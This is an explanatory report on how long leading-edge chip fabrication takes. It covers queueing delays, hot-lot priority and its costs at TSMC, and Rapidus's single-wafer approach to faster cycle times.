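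Planned maintenance also takes tools out of production, and engineers usually have to run test wafers before they return a tool to use. But the fab can choose when to do this maintenance. If it avoids servicing one tool while another in the same group is broken, it can shorten the queue without increasing average uptime.

Furnaces and other batch tools make lots wait both before and after a batch step. A lot may have to wait for others to fill the furnace, or wait for hours if it arrives just after the door closes. Chance and Robinson simulated a small fab that always waited for full batches. When the fab had little work, its average cycle time was almost 70% longer than if it started each furnace with whatever lots were there. The difference disappeared when the fab was very busy, because the furnaces filled up anyway.

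When the batch finishes, all its lots arrive at the next tool together. Suppose four lots leave a furnace at once and the next tool takes 15 minutes for each. They wait 0, 15, 30 and 45 minutes, an average of 22.5 minutes, even if that tool was idle when they arrived. Batch arrivals raise $c_a$ in Kingman's formula for the next tool, and some of the unevenness carries over to later tools.

A fab can't remove much of the delay by fixing one step. On the Seagate line, Rahman and colleagues estimated that halving the wait at the worst step would cut the mean cycle time by 7.2%, and that doing the same at the five worst steps would cut it by about 19%. The worst step also changed during production, from depositing insulating films early on to inspection later. A much faster fab would need improvements, or spare capacity, at many kinds of tool.

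### Why owners accept the queues

Keith and colleagues estimate that a leading-edge fab costs $20 billion to $40 billion or more over its first ten years, and most of that goes on tools. Tools lose value even when idle, while half-finished wafers cost little to store, so it is cheaper to let wafers wait than to let tools sit idle. A queue in front of an expensive tool also means it can keep working if the step before it breaks down for a few hours. One engineer wrote on a forum that the first rule of running a fab is to keep the lithography tools supplied at all times, because so much of the money is tied up in them.

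By Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory, the number of wafers in a fab equals the rate at which they leave multiplied by the cycle time. A fab that finishes 1,000 wafers a day with a cycle time of 120 days has 120,000 wafers in progress, or 4,800 full lots. To halve its average cycle time at the same output, the fab must halve the number of wafers in progress, which requires reducing variability or adding tools.

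However, owners don't run their fabs at the highest possible utilization. Chance and Robinson write that cycle time starts to rise rapidly above about 85% utilization in most fabs, and that planners typically leave about 15% idle time on every group of tools. The acceptable delay depends on the product. An engineer in the SemiWiki discussion, who had studied the economics of cycle time for an industry consortium in the 1990s, said that a diode maker might not care about delay and would just fill the fab. Foundries need shorter cycle times because their customers' markets change. Engineers at a fab with a low yield also need wafers back quickly so they can find the problem and try again.

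When chips are scarce, fabs give more weight to output. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) treats anything above 80% of capacity as full, and puts industry-wide utilization above 95% from December 2020. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected effective utilization of TSMC's 3 nm process to exceed 100% in the second half of 2026. A tool can't be busy for more than 100% of its available time, so this figure must compare output with the fab's nominal capacity, and it can't be used as $\rho$ in Kingman's formula. But it suggests that TSMC's planners have used up most of their usual slack.

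This matters for accelerators because all the main families were moving to 3 nm in 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues. TSMC can't quickly shorten the queue by buying more tools, because it has no free cleanroom space for them. Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for two years. Until new buildings are ready, it could shorten the average queue by starting fewer wafers, though that would make little sense in a shortage, or by reducing variability, which it presumably tries to do already. It could also let some lots go ahead of the rest, which shortens their wait but not the average.

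### Reported cycle times

TSMC doesn't seem to publish cycle times for its leading-edge processes. The closest thing to an official statement came in October 2021, when chief executive C.C. Wei said 3 nm production would start in the second half of 2022 but bring in revenue only in the first quarter of 2023 because of the cycle time. Those dates fit any cycle time up to about nine months. Shilov (2021), in *TSMC Roadmap Update*, linked the delay between production and revenue to a process of well over 1,000 steps.

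The numbers come from people further from the production line. SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, estimates that TSMC's 5 nm process takes about three months and its 3 nm process much longer. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* (2021) gives a figure closer to the manufacturers' own, because chipmakers are the association's members. But it was written to explain to the public why a shortage would take time to fix, and it doesn't specify which processes count as advanced.

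The figure for 2 nm comes from *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025), a trade press article about a conference presentation by Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry. Rapidus is a manufacturer, but the 120 days describes the industry in general, and Rapidus has some reason to make the normal pace look slow because it plans to sell faster production. Culpium's estimate, which includes packaging, comes from a journalist's article that relies on unnamed sources.

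| Date | Process | Reported time | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | "Advanced" | 14–20 weeks | Wafers only | Semiconductor Industry Association, trade body |
| October 2021 | TSMC 5 nm | About 3 months | Wafers only | SemiAnalysis, analysts |
| October 2021 | TSMC 3 nm | Much more than 3 months | Wafers only | SemiAnalysis, analysts |
| September 2025 | 2 nm | About 120 days | Probably wafers only | van Gerven, trade press |
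| Early 2026 | TSMC, leading edge | 4–6 months | Wafers and packaging | Culpium, journalist |

Three to five months is about 91 to 152 days. The Semiconductor Industry Association's range of 98 to 140 days and the figure for 2 nm both fall within that span, and the estimate for 5 nm is at the low end. Subtracting the six weeks the association allowed for packaging and test makes Culpium's range comparable, at about two and a half to four and a half months for the wafers. This is only a rough check, because six weeks is a general figure from 2021 and advanced packaging may take a different amount of time.

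Three to five months also fits the pace per layer that fabs have reported over the years. For 80 layers, it means 1.1 to 1.9 days each. Leachman's 2017 forecast was faster, at 80 to 85 days for a 7 nm process with 80 to 85 layers. That assumes about one day per layer, which is a good pace for a fab that isn't crowded. A cycle time under three months is therefore possible for an ordinary lot, but planning on one now would be optimistic.

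The much longer times sometimes reported in the news are usually lead times. The lead time of more than a year in the headline *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year as Samsung faces Intel* (Tsai, 2026) is consistent with a cycle time of four months, because most of the year may be spent waiting for a production slot.

A reasonable central estimate for an ordinary lot of 3 nm accelerators started today is about four months from blank wafer to finished wafer. The estimates for 5 nm and 2 nm suggest that a process between them would take 90 to 120 days, and crowded fabs are a reason to choose the upper end. SemiAnalysis' remark about 3 nm also supports the upper end, but it concerned the first version of the process, and the later N3E version uses far fewer EUV layers.

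Individual lots can take much more or less time than the average. On the Seagate line, where the mean was 23 days, the fastest lot took 10 days and the slowest took 46. The lots followed seven routes through the fab, so some of that spread comes from differences between products rather than chance. Even so, a program that needs its wafers by a fixed date should start more than one lot or leave several weeks of margin.

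## How hot lots skip the queue, what they save and what they cost

A hot lot of 3 nm accelerators would probably get through the fab in about three months instead of four. A lot with the highest priority might take about two and a half months, or less if it holds only a few wafers. Nearly all of the time saved is waiting time that the fab shifts onto other customers' lots, so it can prioritize only a small share of its wafers.

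### Grades of priority

Fabs rush lots for many reasons, such as research, late orders, important customers or the first silicon of a new product. FabTime (2018), a company that sells software for managing cycle time, divides these lots into two main grades.

A front-of-the-line hot lot goes ahead of the ordinary lots waiting at each tool. It doesn't interrupt the lot the tool is already processing, and the fab doesn't keep the tool free for it. A fab may have several levels within this grade.

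A hand-carry lot gets much higher priority. Staff often hold the next tool idle until the lot arrives, and they may change a tool's setup for it before finishing the other work that needs the current setup. One person on each shift often looks after a single lot. FabTime has heard fabs call these ambulance lots, rocket lots and CEO lots, among other names.

Nobody carries the wafers by hand in a modern fab. An engineer whose company had paid for such a lot explained in jms_embedded's first SemiWiki discussion that the term now means overriding the automatic schedule. Somebody tracks the lot through the whole process and keeps other lots out of its way.

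The same engineer knew of at least two cheaper grades, "hot lot" and "super hot lot". These names aren't standard, and some fabs use "super hot lot" for a lot that has tools reserved for it. A buyer should ask what the fab will do, and especially whether it will reserve tools.

### What happens at each tool

When a tool becomes free, dispatching software ranks the lots that could use it. *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (Tassel, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical set of rules from SMT2020, a public simulation model of a modern fab. Lots with a time limit come first, because after some etching steps the next step has to start within a set period. The remaining lots are ranked by priority. Among lots of equal priority, those that don't need a change of setup go first, and arrival time or lateness settles any remaining ties. Under these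 rules, an ordinary lot that is close to its time limit can go ahead of even the most urgent lot.

Priority also applies between tools. Another engineer in the SemiWiki discussion said that at their fab, a hot lot's carrier goes ahead of others in the queues for overhead vehicles and tool loading ports.

For a hand-carry lot, the fab has to plan ahead. FabTime describes a proposed reservation system that estimates when an urgent lot will reach each step and reserves a suitable tool. The fab can choose how many steps ahead the system looks. Looking further ahead makes it more likely that a tool will be free, but the tool may sit idle longer, particularly if the lot is late.

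How staff handle hot lots also matters. FabTime worked with one large fab on a procedure that limited how many hot lots could run at once and how long each could wait. It also got the people in charge of the key tools to agree beforehand, and software alerted staff to delays. The first lot of an important new product had been 14 days behind schedule but shipped early. That fab made much simpler chips than an AI accelerator, and FabTime was describing its own customer, but the example shows that a late lot can recover lost time partway through.

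### The arithmetic of going first

Queueing theory gives the average waits at a single tool if hot lots go first but don't interrupt a job in progress:

$$W_{\text{hot}} = \frac{R}{1-\rho_h} \qquad\qquad W_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{R}{(1-\rho_h)(1-\rho)}$$

$R$ is the mean work left on the job in progress when a lot arrives, counted as zero if the tool is idle. $\rho$ is the tool's utilization, and $\rho_h$ is the hot lots' share of tool time. The formulas assume that lots arrive at random and that hot and ordinary lots have the same distribution of process times.

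A hot lot has to wait for the job in progress and for any hot lots that arrived before it. By Little's law, the work in those earlier hot lots averages $\rho_h W_{\text{hot}}$, so

$$W_{\text{hot}} = R + \rho_h W_{\text{hot}}$$

which rearranges to the formula above. An ordinary lot waits for the job in progress and for everything already in the queue. It must also wait for every hot lot that turns up while it is waiting, which is why its formula has the extra factor $(1-\rho)$ underneath.

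Suppose the tool is 90% utilized and process times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. With this distribution, a job in progress has an average of one hour left, however long it has been running. The tool is busy 90% of the time, so $R$ is 0.9 hours. Without priorities, every lot would wait nine hours on average, which matches Kingman's approximation. If 10% of the lots are hot, they take up 9% of the tool's time, so $\rho_h$ is 0.09.

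| Share of lots that are hot | Hot lot's wait | Ordinary lot's wait | Increase for ordinary lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.0 hours | – |
| 5% | 0.9 hours | 9.4 hours | 5% |
| 10% | 1.0 hours | 9.9 hours | 10% |
| 20% | 1.1 hours | 11.0 hours | 22% |
| 40% | 1.4 hours | 14.1 hours | 56% |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 32.1 hours | 257% |

The average wait across all lots is nine hours in every row, because priority only changes which lots wait longer. With 10% hot lots, each hot lot saves about eight hours and each ordinary lot loses less than one. At 40%, the hot lots still move quickly, but the delay is spread over fewer ordinary lots, so each of them waits longer. If every lot were hot, the average wait would be nine hours, the same as with no hot lots.

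A hot lot's wait barely depends on how full the fab is. If 10% of lots are hot and utilization rises from 90% to 95%, an ordinary lot's wait grows from 9.9 to 21 hours, while a hot lot's grows from 0.99 to 1.05 hours. Priority therefore saves the most time when a fab is nearly full, as TSMC's 3 nm lines are now.

INFICON's *New Metric*, an article about measuring this effect in FabTime's software, gives an example from a group of lithography tools. Two hot lots arrived when about 25 lots were already waiting. They needed the tool for 0.8 and 0.5 hours, so each waiting lot was delayed by 1.3 hours, or more than 30 hours in total. Hot lots delay other lots in the same way at most of the steps that follow.

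FabTime uses the factor $1/(1-\rho_h)$ to estimate the delay to ordinary lots, but calls this a lower bound because real hot lots also use up capacity through extra setups and half-empty batches. Hand-carry lots do more damage because staff hold tools idle for them, and the fab may never recover output lost at a bottleneck. FabTime thinks this effect is hard to estimate even by simulation, because it depends heavily on how long staff decide to hold each tool.

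### Delays that remain

Under the formula, a hot lot would wait 89% less at this tool. If the same reduction applied to all 80 days of waiting in the earlier example of a 120-day lot, the lot would take about 49 days, with 9 days of waiting and 40 of processing. This is too optimistic, because much of a lot's waiting isn't in a queue that it can jump.

Rahman and colleagues found that transport, loading, rework and holds took up more of the cycle time on Seagate's line than queues did. Priority helps with some of these. For example, an engineer can be on call to clear a hold. But stripping the resist and printing a layer again, when rework requires it, takes as long for a hot lot as for any other.

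A lot may also need one particular tool. In SMT2020, some lots have to return to the same lithography machine for later layers. If that machine is down, a hot lot waits for the repair, even if similar machines are free. Or the fab may have approved only a few tools to run a given recipe. FabTime (2023) recommends at least two for every operation and ideally three or four, but says fabs with plenty of similar tools don't always manage this, especially foundries. An urgent program could ask the foundry to approve more tools for its recipes before the wafers start.

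The overhead transport system can delay every lot in the fab at once. An automation consultant told FabTime that a fab can lose hours of productivity clearing a track that has backed up for even a few minutes.

At a furnace step, a hot lot can wait for other lots to fill the furnace, or the fab can run the furnace nearly empty and lose the unused capacity. The hot lot spends the same hours inside either way.

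Priority doesn't protect the wafers from tool failures, either. An engineer in the SemiWiki discussion said that if an etching tool fails partway through, the wafers inside are usually scrap. A program that sends one urgent lot could lose some or all of its first samples this way, so it should send a second lot some days later.

### What the simulations found

SMT2020 is the more realistic of two simulations that show what priority does across a whole fab. Tassel and colleagues used it to test a scheduler they had trained with machine learning. The two-product version has 1,071 machines in 106 groups and starts with about 3,600 lots in progress. Each product goes through at least 500 steps. The simulation includes breakdowns, maintenance, batches, setups and transport. The researchers ran each scheduler 100 times with different random events, simulating six months of production each time.

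The researchers compared their scheduler with standard rules, including one that favours lots with little time left before their due date relative to their remaining work. All the schedulers put hot lots ahead of ordinary ones. The two products in the model are numbered 3 and 4.

| | Product 3 | Product 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 24.75 days | 14.54 days |
| Hot lots, learned scheduler | 33.6 days | 19.5 days |
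| Hot lots, standard rule | 34.0 days | 19.9 days |
| Ordinary lots, learned scheduler | 63.7 days | 40.8 days |
| Ordinary lots, standard rule | 90.8 days | 50.8 days |

Hot lots took about 35% longer than the theoretical minimum. Ordinary lots took 2.6 to 3.7 times the minimum, consistent with the X-factor of 3 assumed earlier. Hot lots therefore took about 50% less time than ordinary lots under the learned scheduler and about 60% less under the standard rule. The learned scheduler made ordinary lots much faster but hardly changed the hot lots, which already spent little time waiting.

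The researchers also ran the model for a full year. Under the standard rule, ordinary lots of product 3 then took 100.5 days instead of 90.8, presumably because the queues had longer to build up. Hot lots still took about 34 days, which agrees with the formula, in which crowding barely affects them.

SMT2020 also has super hot lots, which rank above hot lots, but for product 3 they took 33.6 days, the same as ordinary hot lots. In this model, the software gives every free tool to a waiting lot if it can, and never holds one for a lot that is about to arrive. The extra rank therefore only lets a lot pass other hot lots, which saves almost no time when there are few of them. A buyer who pays for a higher grade should get reserved tools.

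A lot with 40 days of processing would take 54 days at 1.35 times the minimum. But SMT2020's products are simpler than a 3 nm accelerator, and a real fab can lose time in ways the model doesn't include.

Neuner, Haeussler and colleagues (2022), in *Putting a Price Tag on Hot Lots and Expediting in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, studied what priority costs the fab. Their model is far smaller, with twelve machines and three products that go through 14 to 22 steps each, but it keeps some important features of a fab, such as unreliable machines, furnaces that process batches, and repeated visits to lithography. They compared a fab that treats all lots alike with one that puts hot lots first, with the lithography bottleneck at about 90% or 95% utilization. They ran each setting 100 times for 1,000 simulated days, after a warm-up period.

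They reported costs instead of cycle times. One is the cost of work in process, a fixed daily charge for each unfinished lot in the fab. The fab finished the same number of hot lots with and without priority, so by Little's law cycle time changes by the same percentage as this cost.

At 95% utilization with 20% hot lots, priority cut the hot lots' work-in-process cost by 64%, from 26,677 to 9,602. For ordinary lots, that cost rose by about 16%, from 106,663 to 123,381. The total work-in-process cost hardly changed, so priority had moved the waiting from hot lots to ordinary lots, as the formula predicts. Priority still lowered the overall cost by almost 4%, because hot lots had tight due dates and the fab delivered far fewer of them late.

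With 40% hot lots at the same utilization, the hot lots still spent about 60% less time in the fab, but ordinary lots spent about 41% more. So many ordinary lots were now late that priority brought no significant overall gain. At 90% utilization, priority still brought an overall gain with 40% hot lots. These exact shares shouldn't be applied to a real fab, because they depend on the model's due dates and the size of its lateness penalties. The study also gave late hot lots and late ordinary lots the same penalty. If a late hot lot does more harm than a late ordinary one, as it would in an urgent treaty program, a higher share of hot lots could be worthwhile.

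The model holds some orders back until the fab has room, and hot lots get no priority in that queue. The 64% saving excludes any time spent waiting there. Similarly, a customer who buys hot-lot service from TSMC still needs a production slot first.

### What practitioners report

Forum posts by people in the industry suggest smaller savings than the simulations do. These accounts are anecdotal, and TSMC doesn't publish figures to check them against.

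One engineer told jms_embedded that their company had paid TSMC an extra $2.5 million to get a 5 nm lot ten days sooner, because it had promised a customer chips before Christmas. This was the hand-carried grade, and the lot still took about two months. The engineer didn't say what the ten days were measured against, but SemiAnalysis estimates that an ordinary 5 nm lot takes about three months, so the comparison was probably with one of the cheaper grades. The engineer wasn't sure exactly where the fab saved the time, or whether the cheaper grades included faster mask making.

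In jms_embedded's *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time*, one participant had seen data showing that hot lots save at least 30 days on recent processes, whose cycle times exceed 100 days. A second participant also used the figure of 30 days, and said that for each hot lot, tens of others take a few days longer. If priority only shifted waiting time from one lot to others, saving 30 days on one lot would delay the others by 30 days in total. But if twenty lots each took three days longer, the total delay would be 60 days. These numbers are rough, but idle tools could explain such a gap, and the second participant said that fabs sometimes hold tools for hours.

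Taking 30 days off a 120-day cycle leaves 90. If the 5 nm lot took two months instead of three, the same proportion would cut a hand-carry lot from 120 days to 80. The SMT2020 ratio gives 54 days. The anecdotes deserve more weight because they come from real fabs making similar chips, although "at least 30 days" means the saving could be larger. For planning, about 90 days for a hot lot and 75 for a hand-carry lot seem sensible, give or take a couple of weeks.

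The industry's targets are much more ambitious. ITRS's *Factory Integration* (2015), part of a roadmap the chip industry used to plan its technology, set a target for super hot lots of 0.31 days per mask layer in 2015 and 0.27 by 2030. Its target for ordinary 25-wafer lots was 1.37 days in 2015, falling to about 1.26. At around 0.3 days per layer, an 80-layer chip would take 24 days. The 5 nm lot took two months for 70 to 80 layers, or roughly 0.8 days per layer.

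Much of the difference probably comes from lot size. The roadmap's super hot lots have about five wafers and make up the top 1% of lots, with tools reserved ahead of them. The engineer's 5 nm order was a standard lot, presumably of at least 25 wafers. Forty days of raw process time over 80 layers is 0.5 days per layer, so a full lot couldn't reach 0.3 days per layer even if it never waited.

A smaller lot gets through most tools sooner. In Leachman's example, a lithography step took one minute per wafer plus about 20 minutes of other time, so a lot of 25 wafers took 45 minutes and a lot of five would take about 25. If every step shortened in the same proportion, 40 days of processing would fall to 22, or 0.28 days per layer. Some steps would not shorten, since a furnace takes the same time for five wafers as for a hundred. The roadmap's figures are also targets, and there is little public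 evidence that leading-edge fabs meet them.

Five wafers would still be enough for the first samples. With about sixty large dies per wafer and two dies per accelerator, they could supply up to 150 accelerators before losses. An urgent program should therefore consider running its samples as a small hand-carry lot, which might take around two months, and following it with full-sized hot lots.

### What fabs charge

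The $2.5 million fee works out at $250,000 for each day saved. According to the engineer who paid it, the fee was less than 20% of the cost of the masks and less than 5% of the chip's total one-off cost. An AI accelerator program could easily afford that.

Fabs may set such fees partly to deter customers. Another engineer told jms_embedded that production teams dislike hot lots because many are engineering wafers, which use tool time but don't count towards the day's output target. The engineer thought that hot lots shouldn't be so disruptive unless tools need a new setup, and that the high charges are often a punishment.

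But the fab's real cost could also be high. If staff held a scanner idle for an hour before each of a lot's 80 exposures, and it would otherwise have been printing 250 wafers an hour, the fab would lose 20,000 exposures, enough for 250 finished wafers. A $2.5 million fee would come to $10,000 per lost wafer, which is not excessive for leading-edge work. An hour at every layer is probably an overestimate, though, and a scanner with some slack could make up part of the loss.

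In a model by Neuner and colleagues, taking on urgent orders cost the fab over four times as much per hot lot at 95% utilization as at 90%. This was the cost of accepting orders with tight due dates, before the fab did anything to speed them up. A foundry with full lines therefore has good reason to charge more for urgent orders.

TSMC seems to be charging some customers extra for expedited orders. Fudzilla's *TSMC squeezes chip supply as AI giants fight for N3 capacity* (2025) reported J.P. Morgan's estimate that some customers were paying up to double the normal price for "hot runs", which made up about 10% of production. Zuhair's *TSMC's Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay* reported the same maximum premium and attributed the analysis to the bank's Gokul Hariharan. *TSMC 4Q25 Survey* (2026), a later note from J.P. Morgan's sales desk, again put expedited orders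 at about 10%, at significantly higher prices, and expected the share to fall. These are outside analysts' estimates, not figures from TSMC.

The figure of ten percent of production seems inconsistent with the 5 nm engineer's remark that each line has only a very small number of slots a month, but the two probably refer to different grades of hot lot. The engineer was talking about hand-carry lots, for which the fab has to hold tools. Most hot runs must be front-of-the-line lots, because TSMC couldn't keep tools idle for a tenth of its wafers when its lines are full. Some of the premium may also buy extra wafers rather than speed. Zuhair describes customers paying it to secure an allocation, and in a shortage it is difficult to separate paying for wafers from paying for speed.

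*TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reported in July that customers who need more capacity for high-performance chips than they originally ordered may have to pay another 10% to 15%. That premium is for extra volume and may not make the wafers arrive any sooner.

For a small program, even double the price is affordable. If a 3 nm wafer normally costs $20,000, ten lots of 25 wafers would cost only $5 million more as hot runs.

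### How much of a production run can be hot

FabTime recommends that fabs keep front-of-the-line hot lots to 5% to 10% of the wafers in progress, and finds that 5% is now a common target. Above this range, hot lots delay each other more often, and the delay to ordinary lots grows quickly. FabTime also recommends having no more than one or two hand-carry lots in the fab at a time. With more, the lots start to compete for the same tools, and staff stop taking them seriously.

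This advice comes from a company that works mostly with smaller and older fabs. A very large fab has more tools of each kind, so it could probably handle more than two hand-carry lots. The roadmap's 1% would mean 48 super hot lots in a fab with 4,800 lots in progress, although at five wafers each they would hold much less than 1% of the wafers.

J.P. Morgan's figure of 10% is within FabTime's limit for front-of-the-line lots. The figure is a share of production, while FabTime's limit is a share of work in progress. Hot lots spend less time in the fab, so their share of work in progress is smaller than their share of production. If hot lots take 90 days and ordinary lots take 120, hot lots that make up 10% of output are only about 8% of the wafers in progress. That would put TSMC near the top of FabTime's range.

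A program that needs its first few thousand accelerators could therefore make all of them from hot lots. Its five to ten lots would be about 0.2% of the work in a fab with 4,800 lots in progress, and other customers would hardly notice. But the fab should stagger them. If ten lots arrive together at a single tool that takes 15 minutes per lot, the last one waits two and a quarter hours, whatever its priority.

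A large fleet would use up much more of the allowance. If each lot yields 500 accelerators after losses, a fleet of 300,000 would take 600 lots, or 15,000 wafers. According to Fudzilla, J.P. Morgan expected TSMC's 3 nm output to reach at most 145,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ten percent of that is 14,500 wafers, so the fleet would need the entire hot-lot allowance for about a month. Every other customer who now pays for hot runs would have to return to the ordinary queue.

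A government could order TSMC to make more than 10% of its lots hot lots. In the single-tool example, hot lots still wait less than an hour and a half when they make up 40% of all lots, so the program's wafers would keep moving quickly. Other customers' wafers would wait more than 50% longer at each tool. Such an order might be justified in an emergency, but priority saves each lot only about a month.

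## How fast a fab built for speed could be

Even with no queues, a full lot of 25 wafers would take about 40 days to get through an 80-layer process. A lot with only a few wafers could take half that time or less. Rapidus, the new Japanese foundry, is building its fab to exploit this difference and aims to finish its most urgent lots in 15 days. By early December 2026 it had not published a measured time for a complete chip.

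### Waiting for the rest of the lot

Suppose an etching tool that processes wafers one at a time needs 10 minutes to load a lot, pump out the air and unload the lot, plus two minutes to etch each wafer. A lot of 25 wafers takes 60 minutes, while a lot of one wafer takes 12. In the full lot, each wafer is etched for two minutes and waits 48 minutes while the other 24 wafers are etched.

The 40 days of raw process time include this kind of waiting. The table below shows how far the total would fall with smaller lots if every step shortened in the same proportion as either the etching tool's step or Leachman's lithography step. The lithography step takes about 20 fixed minutes plus one minute per wafer.

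| Wafers in the lot | Like the etching tool | Like the lithography step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 days | 40 days |
| 13 | 24 days | 29 days |
| 5 | 13 days | 22 days |
| 1 | 8 days | 19 days |

Making lots smaller helps less and less as fixed time becomes a larger share of the total. With 20 minutes of fixed time, going from five wafers to one saves only about three days, so a very fast fab also has to shorten loading, pumping and transport.

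Batch tools further limit how much time small lots can save. Most fabs heat two dozen or more wafers at once to anneal or oxidize them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). They also clean wafers in wet benches, which are rows of tanks where a robot dips many wafers together. These steps take as long for one wafer as for a full load, so 20 furnace steps of six hours each would take five days however small the lot.

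Single-wafer processing replaces these batch steps with tools that treat one wafer at a time and use faster recipes. *Single-Wafer Technology in a 300-mm Wafer Fab*, by Ikeda, Nemoto and Funabashi, describes some of the changes they made at Trecenti, a Japanese fab of the early 2000s. They replaced a 10-to-20-minute anneal at around 1,000°C with a 20-second one, and developed cleaning solutions that worked in about a tenth of the usual time.

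Processing wafers one at a time would be impractically slow without faster recipes. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* pointed out that a 15-minute bath for 24 wafers would become six hours if they went in one by one. With a recipe ten times as fast, each wafer would take a minute and a half, so all 24 would take 36 minutes in one chamber or nine minutes in a tool with four chambers.

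### The fab that tried it first

Trecenti was a joint venture between Hitachi and the Taiwanese foundry UMC. Its president was Atsuyoshi Koike, who now runs Rapidus. Koike's *A new fab concept in the 300 mm wafer era* (2000) set out the plan to minimize cycle time by using single-wafer processes throughout.

A simulation from that work still appears in Rapidus' presentations, including Ishimaru (2024), *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*. Compared with a fab that mixes batch and single-wafer tools, an all-single-wafer fab cut cycle time by 40% with 25-wafer lots and by 60% with 13-wafer lots. Ishimaru's slide doesn't give the model's assumptions, such as how busy the fab was. These reductions would shorten a typical 120-day cycle to 72 and 48 days. The second figure is close to Rapidus' 50-day target for ordinary lots, which suggests the target may depend on using lots about half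 the usual size.

Semiconductor Digest's *Is total single wafer the fundamental change the industry needs?* reports that Trecenti normally took one day per mask layer and made a 25-layer chip in a record 5.8 days, which works out to 0.23 days per layer. Ikeda and colleagues report a similar 0.25 days per layer, with high yield. At that rate, an 80-layer chip would take 20 days, but Trecenti's chips were far simpler, and a modern layer may need more steps.

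Trecenti's normal pace of one day per layer was less impressive than its record. It was faster than the 1.4 to 2.8 days that the Berkeley study found at other fabs around 2000, but Leachman later put the best fabs at 0.8 days. The record was about four times as fast as the normal pace, so Trecenti's ordinary lots presumably still spent a lot of time waiting. Single-wafer tools shorten processing, but lots still queue for them when a fab is busy.

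The company did not succeed, and Koike blames its close ties to Hitachi, according to *Rapidus CEO Chasing Single-Wafer-Processing Dream* (Patterson, 2023). If he is right, the failure is weak evidence against the technology, but it also meant the idea was never tested for long at high volume.

### What Rapidus promises

Rapidus was founded in 2022 and bases its 2 nm process on one from IBM. Its fab in Hokkaido uses single-wafer processing for every step up to the finished wafer. In a keynote at the Hot Chips conference, Koike (2025), in *Up and Running with Rapidus*, compared two kinds of fab and attributed the figures to in-house research:

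| | Ordinary lot | Super hot lot |
|---|---|---|
| Fab with batch and single-wafer tools | 120 days | 50 days |
| Fab with single-wafer tools only | 50 days | 15 days |

An urgent customer would buy priority at either kind of fab, so the promised saving is 35 days, from 50 at a conventional fab to 15 at one built for speed. News coverage usually compares the 15 days with the 120 that a conventional fab takes without priority. The 50 days looks optimistic, because the 5 nm lot with the highest priority took about two months.

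Fifteen days for 80 layers is 0.19 days per layer, faster than Trecenti's record on a much simpler chip. Fifteen days is also less than the 19 days in the earlier table for a single wafer with lithography-like fixed times, so Rapidus has to cut the fixed times too. One of the ways it aims to save time is a new transport system, which Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* describes as a grid inspired by warehouse automation and meant to reduce delays in moving wafers between tools.

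### What Rapidus has measured

The only published measurement is for Rapidus's first lot, which entered the line on 16 June 2025. Koike's slides show that wafer processing took 12 days, 18 hours and 44 minutes and ended on 28 June. Testing then continued until 10 July, when Rapidus obtained the electrical characteristics of its transistors. The results therefore came 24 days after the lot entered the line, not 12 days as Converge Digest reported.

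The lot probably didn't go through a complete chip process. The only result Koike showed was a set of current-voltage curves for individual transistors, without units. Testing a transistor takes the transistor layers, some contacts and a little wiring for the probes, while a working accelerator needs many more levels of wiring. Koike did not tell reporters how many functional chips the lot produced, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025).

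Rapidus hasn't published how many mask layers its 12.8-day lot had, so outsiders can't calculate its pace. If the lot had 30 layers, it took 0.43 days per layer, and 80 layers at that pace would take 34 days. If it had 50, it took 0.26 days per layer, and 80 layers would take about 20 days. Either pace would be excellent, but this was the first lot on an almost empty line, so there were almost no queues. The 12.8 days therefore can't be compared with the 50 days promised for ordinary production.

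The table separates results from promises. The per-layer figures for Rapidus' targets assume 80 layers.

| | Time in the fab | Days per layer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trecenti, normal pace | – | 1.0 | Reported result |
| Trecenti, fastest lot | 5.8 days for 25 layers | 0.23 | Reported result |
| Rapidus, first lot | 12.8 days | Unknown | Measured, probably an incomplete chip |
| Rapidus, ordinary lots | 50 days | 0.63 | Target |
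| Rapidus, super hot lots | 15 days | 0.19 | Target |

No measured cycle time from 2026 seems to be public. Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* reports that wafers were moving through the line that year to characterize transistors and collect data for the process design kit, which holds the rules and models that customers need to design chips for a process. In November, a spokesperson said that details of the company's research and development were confidential, EconoTimes reported in *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*.

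*Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that Rapidus had working transistors but was having trouble turning them into working memory cells. SRAM is the fast memory built into a logic die, and every AI accelerator contains a lot of it. If the report is right, Rapidus was still struggling to make a basic part of an accelerator almost a year and a half after its first lot.

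### Cost, yield and the missing volume

Single-wafer tools are more complex and expensive than batch tools, and they usually have lower throughput. The difference in throughput depends on the recipe. A furnace that processes eight lots in 12 hours turns out about 17 wafers an hour. A single-wafer chamber that needs two minutes per wafer, including handling, turns out 30. But if a film takes half an hour per wafer to grow, the fab has to buy eight or nine chambers to replace one furnace.

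Rapidus replies that better yield and tighter control will justify the higher initial cost. It also plans to charge about $20,000 for a 2 nm wafer, less than TSMC, according to Shilov's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (2026). That price doesn't prove that Rapidus's costs are low, because the Japanese government is its largest shareholder and has planned about ¥2.9 trillion in support, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026).

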